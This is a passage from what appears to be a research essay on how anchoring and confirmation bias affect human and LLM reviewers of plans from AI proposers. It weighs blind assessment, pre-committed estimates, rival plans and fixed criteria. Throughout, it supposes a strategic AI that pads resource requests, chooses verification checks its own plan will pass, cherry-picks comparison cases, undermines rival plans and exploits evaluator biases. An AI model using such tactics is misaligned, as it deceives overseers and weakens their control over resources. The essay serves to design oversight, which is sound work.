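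According to the extended version, *Confirmation bias* (2025), reading both arguments made people follow the model less. The average shift would have taken someone who began 50% confident in the model's answer to 74% if they had read the arguments, and to 83% if they had not. People who read both were also more accurate when the model was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that analysis. Across all questions, people who read the arguments got 73% right and the others got 69%, which was not a significant improvement. Someone who always agreed with the model would have scored 75%.

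Some participants caught the model's mistakes by questioning it. In 72 conversations, a participant reached the right answer even though the model's answer was wrong. In 40 of these, the participant drew out contradictions, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that a competently deceptive model would be unlikely to contradict itself.

### Research that starts from the proposal

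Looking for outside evidence seems a stronger defence than thinking harder about the proposal. Recchia and colleagues tested this in their main experiment, in which 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom each answered 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Few of the freelancers knew much about any of these subjects.

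For each question, participants first said how likely they thought each answer was. They then read GPT-4's answer and explanation and gave their probabilities again. After about 20 minutes of web research without AI tools, they gave a final judgment. The researchers had told them that the model was right most of the time but not always, and it was right on 75% of the questions. Half of the participants also received a checklist that GPT-4 had written to help people evaluate its answer.

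Research made participants more confident in both GPT-4's right and wrong answers, though confidence in the wrong ones rose less. Final accuracy was 74% without the list of checks and 73% with it. Participants spent up to 16 hours each on research and did no better than someone who accepted every answer unread.

Offering a bonus for correct answers didn't solve the problem. The extended version reports that the last 39 participants could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer, and they too became more confident in the model's wrong answers. The researchers changed other instructions at the same time, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the bonus.

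Further research can fail to protect the evaluator partly because it starts from the claims in the proposed answer. Someone who has just read that a Lojban word means "cry" looks up that word. If the dictionary confirms the meaning, the whole answer seems more likely to be right, even if the mistake is elsewhere in the sentence. Most statements in a wrong answer are true, so a person who checks them one by one will mostly find confirmation. Selective accessibility is a similar effect in memory, in which people who have seen an anchor more easily recall information consistent with it.

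Several participants also wrote that they had become more confident in the model's answer because they had found nothing against it. One did not understand the legal question well enough to decide and went with the model because it was usually right.

That reasoning is not entirely wrong. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and a search turns up a contradiction for 5% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, a search that finds nothing should raise confidence:

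0.75 × 0.95 / (0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.70) ≈ 0.80

A search that finds a contradiction should lower confidence to 33%. For wrong answers, 70% of searches find nothing and 30% find a contradiction, so average confidence should fall from 75% to about 66%, but in the experiment it rose. The participants therefore gave too much weight to agreement, gave too little weight to contradictions, or searched where contradictions were unlikely to appear.

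The list of checks made no significant difference to accuracy overall. Among the first 67 participants, those who had the list did slightly worse. Experts later reviewed the lists for the 12 questions that GPT-4 had got wrong. They thought that only 39% of the suggested checks were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer. Among the checks that GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was still only 55%. GPT-4 had no incentive to mislead anyone, but a misaligned proposer could choose checks that its plan would pass and put those in the "how to verify this plan" section.

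Ten more people researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers. They averaged 73%, so reading the answers neither raised nor lowered average accuracy. But these ten varied much more, from 50% to 90%, and the best two outscored all 106 people in the main experiment. Those who had read GPT-4's answers clustered around the model's own score, presumably because they tended to repeat its mistakes. If so, a second reviewer who has read the same proposal would catch few of the errors that the first one missed.

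Recchia and colleagues caution that they tested only simple methods, questions with two possible answers, and people without expertise. Confirmation bias might be weaker when the judges are experts, answers are easier to check, or two models argue over several rounds. The group that saw no model answers was also too small for a firm comparison.

The experiment did not test a strategic proposer or a padded figure, and GPT-4's errors were ordinary mistakes. An engineer reviewing a coding agent's request may have an advantage over these participants, because they can check the agent's claims against records of earlier jobs. But if the plan cites six similar jobs, the engineer has a reason to look up only those six. If the agent picked the six most expensive, every figure the engineer checks will be correct, but the request will still look more reasonable than it is.

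## How much does blind assessment help?

Blind assessment keeps some or all of the proposal from the reviewer, at least for a while. This matters because an engineer who has read a request for 1,000 hours can no longer make an estimate without knowing that figure. In the computing example, an operator could hide which model made the request, or the 1,000 hours and the reasons for it. The operator could also have the reviewer write down an estimate after seeing only the project's goal, and then show them the rest.

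| What the reviewer does not see | What this removes | What can still sway the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the proposal | Trust or distrust based on a name or title | The figure, the reasons and the wording |
| Figures, scores and reasons | The number and the facts chosen to support it | The choice of plan and any clues to its size |
| The whole proposal, until they record an estimate | Any influence on the recorded estimate | Everything, once they read the proposal |

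Blind assessment hides the proposer's name, but reviewers still see its number, so it can't stop strategic anchoring by itself. It could still help if reviewers give more weight to a number from a source they respect.

### Hiding who made the proposal

Language models sometimes judge the same text differently when told that a different author wrote it. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models write 4,800 statements on 24 contested topics, such as pandemic lockdowns and Taiwan's sovereignty. The same models then rated their agreement with every statement under ten conditions. One condition named no author, and the others credited the statement to a person, to someone from a particular country, or to a language model.

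When no author was named, average agreement was above 90%. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement by 6% overall and by 24% on politics and international relations. On those topics, Grok 2's agreement fell by 14% and o3-mini's by 3%, while Mistral's drop of about 5% could have been chance. DeepSeek rated one statement in favour of Taiwan's independence 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to a person from China. Its output said that a Chinese author should support the official position. Germani and Spitale suggest that the models rate a statement by how well it fits the views expected of its author.

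Saying that a person or a language model had written the statements, which is the label that matters most for an AI proposer, changed average agreement by less than 1%. Even without a label, o3-mini and Mistral agreed slightly more with their own statements, so hiding the author didn't make the models entirely neutral. All four models are now old, and agreeing with an opinion is different from approving a plan.

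People also seem to use advice in much the same way whether it is labelled as human or AI. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2021), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, gave more than 1,100 crowdworkers advice that supposedly came from an AI or from other people. Participants' beliefs about whether people or AI did better at the task affected whether they took the advice, but those who took it used it similarly under both labels. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, plotted data from four of these tasks, in which the advice was identical and only the label differed, and again found that people changed their minds similarly.

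Claims of expertise can influence evaluators. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), people rated the overall quality of the same AI-written advice 0.47 standard deviations higher when it was labelled "Expert" than when it had no label. Brown and colleagues found that an LLM judge deferred most to notes attributed to a domain expert. Labels that don't claim expertise can also affect trust. Participants in *Label Over Logic?* (2026) trusted comments labelled as human-written more than those labelled as AI-written, and source labels biased people more than language models when they judged faulty arguments. An operator who wants to limit these effects could start by deleting lines such as "a senior engineer has checked this plan".

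However, a proposer's identity can be useful information. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) cites several experiments in which people relied more on systems they had heard were more accurate, or had seen be more accurate. Replacing the proposer's name with a record of what it requested in the past and what it actually used would keep the useful information.

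### Hiding the figures and the reasons

A direct way to stop an LLM judge from anchoring on an earlier score is to leave the score out, but this withholds useful information when the score is right. Preiss and Yang (2026), in *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, measured what models gain from a correct score. Two to four specialists had rated each of 98 health research papers from 1 to 4. Three language models reviewed the papers, with and without the specialists' rounded average score in the prompt.

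Seeing the specialists' score made the models' own scores more accurate in every setup. The share that matched it exactly rose by 6 to 20 percentage points, and the largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, went from 64% to 84%. This is close to the most that a supplied score could help, because the researchers measured accuracy against that same score. A proposer's score for its own work would be less reliable.

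When Preiss and Yang tried every score from 1 to 4 on each paper, the final score matched the supplied one 32% of the time, so the models were not simply copying it. A model that ignored the supplied score would have matched it 25% of the time, since one of the four would always agree with its own. The correct scores may have had more influence than this suggests because they were more plausible. Most of the papers deserved about a 3, so a supplied score of 1 would often have looked implausible.

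The supplied score also changed the reasons in the reviews. When a model corrected a score that had been too low, its review described more strengths and fewer weaknesses. When it corrected a score that had been too high, it wrote less about novelty and world-leading work. But for papers that the models had first overrated, the reviews covered only about a quarter of the specialists' reasons for a lower score, whether or not the model corrected its score.

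A judge that has seen a proposer's score of 9 out of 10 might write a review full of strengths, and the review would look like separate support for the 9. Reading a judge's reasons is therefore not a reliable way to check that it assessed the proposal independently.

Hiding a figure can also be difficult. If a plan lists 40 runs of 15 hours each, a reviewer can still calculate the total after it has been deleted. Deleting the run times as well removes facts that the reviewer might need to judge whether the plan makes sense.

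### When hiding a figure does more harm than good

The weighted-average model shows when losing the figure's information matters more than avoiding the anchoring. As before, the error of a reviewer who sees the figure is (w − w*)(a − v), where w* is the weight the figure deserves as evidence. A reviewer who never sees the figure gives it no weight, so the error is −w*(a − v). Hiding the figure therefore reduces the error only when w* is less than half of w.

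The table applies this to the request for 1,000 hours, with w at 0.4:

| Weight the request deserves | Correct judgment | Error if the reviewer sees the figure | Error if the figure is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | +240 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 460 | +180 | −60 |
| 0.2 | 520 | +120 | −120 |
| 0.3 | 580 | +60 | −180 |
| 0.4 | 640 | 0 | −240 |

Blinding helps most when the proposer's figures carry little information. If the proposer is mostly honest, blinding makes the reviewer grant too little. This comparison assumes that granting an hour too many is as bad as granting an hour too few, which is reasonable for computing time. But when the figure is a low estimate of the risk of losing data, wrongly approving the plan may be far worse than wrongly refusing it. This favours hiding the estimate even when it deserves more weight than blinding gives it.

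### Estimating before reading

A reviewer can avoid some of this loss by making an estimate before reading the request. The final judgment then includes the proposer's information, but it is open to anchoring again.

A study of pathologists suggests how strong that anchoring could be. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, first unaided and later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In a regression predicting the second estimate, the expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44. A ten-second countdown raised the AI's weight from 0.41 to 0.48.

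Suppose the reviewer in the computing example writes down 400 hours, reads the request for 1,000, and applies the same weights. Leaving out the regression's constant term, the final judgment is:

0.55 × 400 + 0.44 × 1,000 = 660

The model would get the 600 hours it wanted, even though the reviewer had a clean estimate on file.

But the timing of the two estimates makes 660 an unreliable forecast. The experts gave them two weeks apart so that the first wouldn't affect the second. In the second round, they saw the image and the AI's figure together, so the study measures how much experts rely on an AI's figure that they see from the start. A reviewer who wrote down 400 a minute before seeing the AI's figure may be less swayed by it.

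The 0.44 may also overstate the AI's influence, because no group repeated the task without the AI. An expert who looks at the same image twice will give slightly different answers. Since the AI's figure and the expert's second look both depend on the true percentage, the AI's figure would help predict the second answer even if the expert ignored the AI.

Relying on the AI often helped the experts, whose average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. But in 7% of the AI-aided estimates, an expert first judged correctly whether a sample passed the 25% threshold for a DNA test, then switched to the wrong side because of the AI. Unlike a strategic proposer, the AI made ordinary mistakes and had nothing to gain from the answer.

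Experiments in which people estimate, receive advice and then revise are closer to this kind of review, and they suggest that people still move a long way from an estimate they have committed to. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way toward advice on average, and a study in which general practitioners moved about 54% of the way toward an AI's assessment of cancer risk. At those rates, our reviewer's revised estimate would be 580 or 724 hours.

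### When the first answer becomes the anchor

By contrast, radiologists who reached their own conclusions before seeing an AI's hardly changed them. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's conclusions along with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own conclusions first and could revise them after seeing the AI's.

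Those eight revised only 70 of 10,560 conclusions, about 5% of those where they disagreed with the AI. The order made a modest difference to final results. When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who had seen the flag from the start reported the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who had decided first. For findings that needed urgent care, the difference almost disappeared (67% and 65%).

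Deciding first did not clearly make the radiologists more accurate. On findings where experts usually agree, the radiologists who decided first did better than the others when the AI was wrong (66% versus 62% correct) and worse when it was right (94% versus 96%). Their overall accuracy was 90%, compared with 91% for the others. The AI alone scored 94%, so the radiologists would have been more accurate if they had followed it more often. The study had too few participants to detect small differences in accuracy.

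Committing to an answer also seemed to make the radiologists less troubled by disagreement with the AI. When they saw something the AI had not flagged, those who had decided first wanted a colleague's opinion 6% of the time, compared with 11% for the others. The first group also found the AI useful for half as many images.

Kovach and colleagues found similar stubbornness in a larger, newer experiment of their own. In it, 377 people judged how likely it was that someone in a photograph was over 21, then saw an AI's recommendation and could revise their answer. They left it unchanged in 79% of 60,252 cases. Much of this was reasonable, because the AI often agreed with them. But the AI was right 76% of the time and people's first judgments only 61%, so they could probably have relied on it more. They changed their estimates most when the AI contradicted a belief they had been sure of, so a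 confident first estimate does not guarantee that someone will resist a contrary proposal.

The type of answer may explain why the pathologists revised theirs and the radiologists didn't. A pathologist can shift an estimate from 30% to 40% without admitting a mistake, but a radiologist has to reverse a diagnosis. If that explains the difference, estimating first should protect a decision to approve or refuse better than it protects an estimate of hours.

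Deciding first may help most when the advice is wrong. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed people pictures of meals and asked them to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time, suggested an answer. Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click to see it.

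The researchers pooled these last three groups. When the AI was wrong, people in the pooled groups followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw the suggestion immediately. They found the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8%. People who had no AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions. Over all the questions, the pooled groups were no more accurate than the people who saw the suggestion immediately. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so a forced wait may work as well as a recorded answer.

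### Making the recorded estimate count

A blind estimate doesn't help if the reviewer records 400 hours, then approves 660, and nobody acts on the difference. One option is to make the estimate binding, so the reviewer can't approve more than 400 hours. This removes the anchor's influence, but an honest model with a good reason to need 600 hours would get too few.

A better option is to require more scrutiny when the gap is large. For example, any request more than 25% above the recorded estimate could go to a second reviewer or require a short test run. This should happen automatically, since the radiologists who had committed to an answer were less inclined to ask for help when they disagreed with the AI. A proposer that knew the rule and guessed the estimate correctly would ask for 500 hours, the most it could request without triggering the extra scrutiny, so its gain would be limited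 to 100 hours.

Disagreeing with the AI should not create extra work for the reviewer. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Half of them had to enter the correct value whenever they marked a figure as wrong. This group made fewer corrections and accepted more errors. Their overall accuracy did not suffer, because they also rejected fewer correct figures, but accepting more errors is still a problem if approving a bad plan does more harm than questioning a good one. If reviewers must do extra paperwork whenever their own estimate is far from the AI's, they will learn to report one that is closer.

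An operator can also use recorded estimates to calculate how much weight each reviewer places on a request. For the reviewer who moves from 400 to 660, the weight is 260/600, or about 0.43. The operator could compare this with the weight that past requests turned out to deserve.

Forensic science has a stricter version of estimating first, called linear sequential unmasking, which Itiel Dror and colleagues set out in 2015. A fingerprint examiner documents the print from the crime scene before seeing the suspect's print. The procedure limits how far the examiner can change the first analysis afterwards, to keep the suspect's print from biasing it. In 2021 Dror and Jeff Kukucka extended the method to other expert decisions, advising experts to start with the most relevant, most objective and least suggestive information.

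A reviewer of computing requests could work in the same way. They would estimate the hours needed from the project's goal, revise the estimate after reading the planned experiments, and see the requested total last, giving a reason for each change. Suppose their estimate rises from 400 to 520 hours when they learn that every experiment needs several repeats, and from 520 to 640 when they see that the request is for 1,000. The operator can then see that half of the increase came from the need for repeats and half from seeing the requested total. Anchoring would show up in the second half, although the requested total may also deserve some weight.

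For an LLM judge, an operator can fully enforce the order by having one copy of the model make the estimate and another read the request. Asking a single copy to do both is less reliable. Huang and colleagues got mixed results when they had models set their own standard first.

### A plan still has to be read

A reviewer can estimate computing time from a project's goal, but can't responsibly approve a database change without reading which tables it alters. Before reading the plan, they can write down the highest risk they would accept, the tables the job should need to touch, and anything that would make them refuse, then compare the plan with these notes. Once they read it, the proposer's choice of steps and risks will still shape what they think about, and they may never think of a danger that is missing from both the notes and the plan.

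Estimating first also helps only if the reviewer knows enough to make a reasonable estimate. A reviewer who has never seen this kind of experiment will be guessing, and will have good reason to abandon the guess after seeing the request.

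## How much do independently generated alternatives help?

A reviewer who can't estimate the hours for a new kind of experiment can ask other models to plan it, as Drexler's open agency model recommends. A plan, or even a bare estimate, from a source that hasn't seen the first proposal can weaken the anchor by giving the reviewer another figure to weigh against the request. Only a workable plan can also reduce the proposer's agenda power, by giving the reviewer something better to fall back on than an unfinished project.

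### Diluting the anchor

Suppose that two other models estimate the job in the computing example without seeing the request for 1,000 hours, and come up with 420 and 380. The average of the three figures is 600. If the reviewer anchors on that average with a weight of 0.4, their judgment is:

0.6 × 400 + 0.4 × 600 = 480

Without the other estimates, it would have been 640. The proposer can still shift an average, though. To get the 600 hours it wants, it would have to ask for 1,900, which would raise the average to 900. This would work only if the reviewer still found such a request credible.

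The median is safer. If a program calculates the median and shows the reviewer only that figure, 420, the reviewer's judgment is 408. The proposer gains nothing by asking for more, because any request above 420 leaves the median unchanged. But the highest figure may be right. If every experiment needs several repeats and only the first model's estimate includes them, using the median discards the best of the three estimates. An operator could order a short test run whenever one figure is far from the others.

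The idea that people average several anchors is also only an assumption. The law students in Imhoff and Nickolaus's experiment seemed to follow one side or the other. A reviewer who follows just one figure might choose 1,000, which is another reason to calculate the median before the reviewer sees anything.

Alternatives may help even if they don't argue against the first proposal. In *Multiple Explanation* (1995), Edward Hirt and Keith Markman had people explain one or two possible outcomes of an event before judging how likely the outcomes were. Explaining two outcomes reduced bias in all three experiments, even when the second was not the opposite of the first. The effect depended on people finding the alternative plausible. A rival estimate of 420 hours should therefore make a reviewer reconsider an estimate of 1,000, while a rival estimate of 20 probably won't. In the preliminary experiment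 by Recchia and colleagues, people similarly followed a model less after reading its arguments for both answers.

### A better fallback

If the reviewer can only accept or refuse, and a refusal leaves the project with 100 hours, a reviewer who prefers 400 will accept a plan for 700, because 700 is no further from 400 than 100 is. If there is also a rival plan for 450 hours, the reviewer will choose that instead, because it is only 50 hours too many. To beat the rival, the first proposer has to ask for less than 450, which reduces the excess it can obtain from 300 hours to fewer than 50.

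The rival plan helps even when the reviewer is still anchored. After a request for 1,000 hours and with a weight of 0.4, the reviewer thinks 640 is about right. The rival's 450 is 190 hours away from that and the request is 360 away, so the reviewer prefers the rival. More generally, with a weight of one half or less, the reviewer's judgment never passes the midpoint between their own estimate and the request, so any rival between those two figures will look closer to right than the request does. Choosing between plans is less exposed to anchoring than naming a figure, because an anchored reviewer will name one that is too high.

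All of this assumes that both plans would do the same work and that the reviewer believes they would. If nobody could carry out the 450-hour plan, the fallback is still 100 hours. A strategic proposer therefore has reason to cast doubt on its rivals or to submit its request so late that nobody has time to write another.

Competition can also replace the original problem with forecasts that are too low. If only the author of the chosen plan gains, each proposer does best by undercutting the others, and the resulting forecasts resemble those for the transport projects that ran over budget. Keeping the runner-up's plan on file gives some protection when the winner later asks for more hours, but only if the runner-up could take over half-finished work.

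### Comparing plans side by side

In *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias* (2016), Iris Bohnet, Alexandra van Geen and Max Bazerman had evaluators choose candidates for a task based on expected performance. Evaluators who compared candidates relied more on past performance and less on gender stereotypes than those who considered one candidate at a time.

This is likely because a single candidate or plan is hard to rate with nothing to compare it to. A reviewer who sees only one plan relies on whatever reference point is available, which may be the proposer's own figure. The study was about hiring and used no numerical anchor, so it is only indirect evidence for reviewing plans side by side.

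*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) distinguished LLM judges that compare two answers, judges that score one answer alone, and judges that also receive a reference solution. For research plans, comparison seems to add little. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gave models pairs of AI safety research proposals and tested whether they could tell which one experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of pairs when it saw both proposals together and 58% when it scored each one separately, a difference of about two of the 92 pairs.

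Comparison also introduces a new weakness, sensitivity to order. Reversing the two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Baig and colleagues therefore ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results, but the models most sensitive to order still tended to do worse. An operator who compares plans only once should at least randomise the order, so that no proposer can gain by submitting early.

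### Judges that write their own answer

An LLM judge can produce its own alternative by answering the question before grading another model's answer. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 11 judges on tasks including exam questions, arithmetic problems and writing. Weaker models supplied the answers, and the judges marked each one correct or incorrect.

Under ordinary step-by-step instructions, knowing the answer to a question helped judges surprisingly little when they marked other answers to it. Lin and colleagues found that the correlation between answering correctly and marking correctly, after controlling for whether the answer under review was right, was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and task. The judges also marked too many answers correct, overstating the share that were right by an average of 11 to 22 percentage points, depending on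 the judge.

The researchers then put each judge's own answer, written in a separate run, into the grading prompt as the reference. The correlation rose by about 0.35 on average and exceeded 0.5 in 22 of the 33 cases, so the judges were now making more use of their own knowledge.

Using its own answer as a reference helps a judge only if the judge knows enough. On MMLU Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, judges with such a reference outperformed ordinary judges once they could answer more than half the questions correctly, but their marking got worse below that level. Lin and colleagues warn that the 50% threshold will differ between tasks, but the reason for it applies generally. A judge that is right 40% of the time and rejects every answer that differs from its own will reject 60% of correct answers.

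A judge's wrong answer is more dangerous for approval when it matches the proposer's, because it will appear to confirm the proposal. The study's 11 judges are also now old, and its tasks had a right answer or a known human preference, whereas a plan can differ from the judge's own plan and still be good.

### A scored example as a reference

A cheaper alternative is to show the judge another piece of work with its score. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) tested this on 1,753 questions, each with one right answer and three worse ones. The judge scored every answer from 1 to 10 and succeeded only if the right answer scored higher than all three others.

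| What GPT-5.4 received | One score per answer | Average of eight scores |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| A scored good answer to another question | 72.4% | about the same |
| A scored bad answer to another question | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| A one-sentence criterion for the type of task | 74.7% | 83.6% |

The scored example helped by one or two points, but it didn't help when the researchers averaged eight scores. An example from an unrelated type of task helped as much as one from the same type, so the judge probably used the example to decide what a given score meant and learned little from it about the question.

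In the experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues, by contrast, an earlier low score for the same piece of work lowered most judges' ratings. A score can therefore distort a rating or slightly improve it, depending on what the score describes. Lail and Markham picked their examples at random from other questions, but a proposer allowed to choose the example would have a strong incentive to pick a bad one that made its own plan look better.

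Averaging eight scores had a larger effect than any example, but part of the gain came from reducing ties from 20.4% of questions to 4.5%. Averaging removes only random variation between scores, so if a request for 1,000 hours pulls each of the eight judgments upward, it also raises their average.

### What breaks independence

A rival that reads the first proposal is no longer independent. Suppose two models would each have estimated 400 hours on their own, but they see the request for 1,000 first and give it a weight of 0.31, the rough estimate for the German judges. Each now estimates 586 hours. These estimates dilute the anchor less than independent ones would, and if the models are offering rival plans, the first proposer can ask for almost 586 hours and still win.

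| Figures available to the reviewer | Judgment if anchored on the mean | Judgment if anchored on the median |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 alone | 640 | 640 |
| 1,000, 420 and 380 (independent) | 480 | 408 |
| 1,000, 586 and 586 (rivals saw the request) | 530 | 474 |
| 1,000, 950 and 400 (one rival also pads) | 553 | 620 |
| 1,000, 1,000 and 1,000 (all slanted alike) | 640 | 640 |

The fourth row shows where the median fails. The median of three figures excludes a single inflated one, but it is itself inflated if two are too high. When most of the proposers may be slanted, the mean has a smaller error. If all three are slanted alike, the extra figures don't help the reviewer.

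An operator can leak the original figure without noticing, for example by asking a second model for "an alternative to this 1,000-hour plan." Baig and colleagues took more care when they generated proposals for their test. They had Claude Opus 4.6 infer what question might have led to each of 93 human-written proposals. They discarded questions that revealed a proposal's key insight, then had the same model write new proposals from the remaining questions alone.

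An operator could use this method to get alternatives to a plan whose details no other model has seen. But a question inferred from the proposer's plan may still reflect the proposer's view of the problem, so it's better to start from the original goal if someone has written it down.

Models can also resemble one another without any leak, because they learn from much of the same text. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had three frontier models judge points made in reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. It measured agreement with AC1, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when two raters always agree. On whether a point was significant, pairs of models scored 0.83 to 0.88, pairs of one model and one person scored 0.43 to 0.55, and pairs of people scored 0.44.

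The models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, so their judgments were not obviously worse. But three models that share a standard do not provide three independent opinions. The models agreed more with one another than with people, and this gap was smaller on whether a point was correct (0.86 to 0.91 between models, and 0.77 to 0.86 between models and people). This suggests that models' judgments are most alike where the answer is a matter of judgment.

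A standard formula shows how much shared errors cost. If one estimate is typically wrong by s hours, and the errors of any two estimates have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of the average of n estimates is:

error = s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With s at 100 hours and no correlation, averaging four estimates cuts the error to 50 hours. With a correlation of 0.5, averaging four estimates cuts it only to 79 hours, and averaging a hundred cuts it to 71, about the same as averaging two independent estimates. The formula covers errors that fall on either side of the truth. If every model overestimates by 100 hours, the average will also be 100 hours too high.

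How closely the evaluator is related to the model that wrote each plan also affects which plan it chooses. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) cites research in which LLM judges favoured their own answers and those of closely related models. An evaluator that writes the rival plan may therefore prefer it because it wrote it. A proposer from the same model family as the evaluator may get a similar advantage.

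This bias is hard to measure, because a judge that gives its own work high scores may do good work. *Play Favorites* (2025) deals with this by comparing the judge's scores with those of an independent judge, such as a person, and adjusting for some judges being more generous to everybody. The simplest precaution is to use different model families for the proposer, the rival and the judge, though the results on shared standards suggest that this won't make them fully independent.

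### Exploiting the evaluator without an agreement

Proposers can push an evaluator the same way without communicating. If a developer trains several models separately and rewards each for the hours it obtains, all of them may learn to pad their requests.

*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulated something similar in online shopping. Six sellers competed to be chosen by an AI shopping agent. They could pay for prominence and rewrite their product descriptions, using tactics such as price anchors and keywords. A platform decided the order in which the agent saw the products. The sellers and the platform learned by trial and error over 20,000 rounds, without exchanging messages or observing one another's strategies.

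The agent was a formula instead of a live language model. A product's score rose with its quality and fell with its price, and the formula added to the score if the product was near the top of the list, had an endorsement or had a manipulative description. Affonso set the size of these biases to match published measurements of language models. Consumer surplus is the quality of the chosen product minus its price.

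| Who learned to exploit the agent | Change in consumer surplus |
|---|---|
| Platform only | −27.0% |
| Sellers only | +9.6% |
| Both | −37.1% |

If the two effects had simply added up, consumers would have lost 17.4%. The sellers did no harm while the platform ranked products by quality, because the better sellers earned more and could spend more on their descriptions. Once the platform ranked by payment, the worse sellers could buy the positions the agent favoured.

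Part of this result follows from Affonso's formula, which makes a manipulative description more effective when the product is easier to see. But the combined harm persisted across many variations of the simulation, and disappeared when Affonso removed the agent's biases. The simulation shows what could happen to an evaluator with these biases, but doesn't measure how often it happens.

In a review system, whatever collects, orders and summarises the plans plays the platform's role. If that is a model with its own interest in the outcome, having six competing proposers may not protect the reviewer. Position was the main source of harm in the simulation, causing a 29.4% loss on its own, whereas manipulative descriptions alone left consumers slightly better off. A program that shuffles the plans at random would remove most of the opportunity for this harm with very little effort.

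### When the evaluator can't tell which plan is better

Rival plans are least useful to an evaluator that can neither write a good plan nor recognise one. *TASTE* is the best available test of whether models can recognise a good plan. Ten researchers, with six months to four years of experience in AI safety, scored 135 research proposals written by Opus 4.6. They scored the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

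Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and the other models scored lower, down to about 41%. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5 was only just better than guessing, and no other model was clearly better.

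Newer models did not do reliably better. Baig and colleagues tested models released between about October 2025 and August 2026, and the later models' results were as hard to distinguish from guessing as the earlier ones', except for Fable 5's.

The 77% somewhat overstates how well people do, because it covers only the clearest cases. Before the researchers discussed their judgments and the confident ones were selected, they agreed with one another on 53% of pairs, barely better than chance. Some of the disagreement was avoidable, since in 17% of the cases they discussed, one of them had misread the proposal. In others they disagreed about how well a technique would work, or about how to weigh importance against feasibility.

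A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest reasoning setting and 60% at its highest. It was the only model that improved with more reasoning both when comparing proposals and when scoring them individually.

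A weak judge may also approve nearly everything. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, identified only 5.4% of the research proposals that experts considered unsound. More aggressive instructions raised this to 55.6%, but the model then rejected about a quarter of the sound ones.

Good alternatives are also difficult to write. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared research ideas from language models with work that researchers in the same field later published. The models resembled researchers more in what they read than in what they proposed, and newer models did not close the gap. Reviewers thought the ideas with no human counterpart were the least likely to succeed. A weak alternative can do harm, because it may make another plan look better by comparison.

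These tests differ considerably from a padded request. None of the proposals came from a model trying to mislead its judge, and research taste is among the hardest things to assess. An evaluator that can't rank two research ideas may still see that one plan takes 450 hours and another takes 700 for the same experiments. Alternative plans should therefore help a weak evaluator most when they differ in something it can count.

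If the evaluator can't tell which plan is better, choosing at random has some merit. A padded plan that would have passed against a poor fallback has a 50% chance against one rival and a 20% chance against four, and the proposer can't improve those odds by changing its opening figure. The operator would have to limit each proposer to one entry, and would get an average plan instead of the best one. But an evaluator with biases that a proposer can exploit could do worse than choosing at random.

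### Criteria fixed before anyone reads a plan

A reviewer who writes down criteria and limits before reading any proposal doesn't need a rival proposal. In the computing example, the project's goal would determine the limits, which might be 450 hours and at least 80% of the tests.

The evidence that criteria help LLM judges is modest but fairly direct. For each type of task, Lail and Markham added one sentence telling the judge what mattered, such as whether every step of a calculation was correct. They fixed the wording before collecting any data, so they couldn't choose whichever version happened to work. Accuracy rose by 3.0 percentage points with one score per answer and by 2.1 with eight.

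Most of the first gain came from mathematics, where accuracy rose by 12 points. Three of the other four categories showed little or no clear improvement. Lail and Markham work for Composo AI, a vendor in this field. None of the answers they tested came from a strategic proposer.

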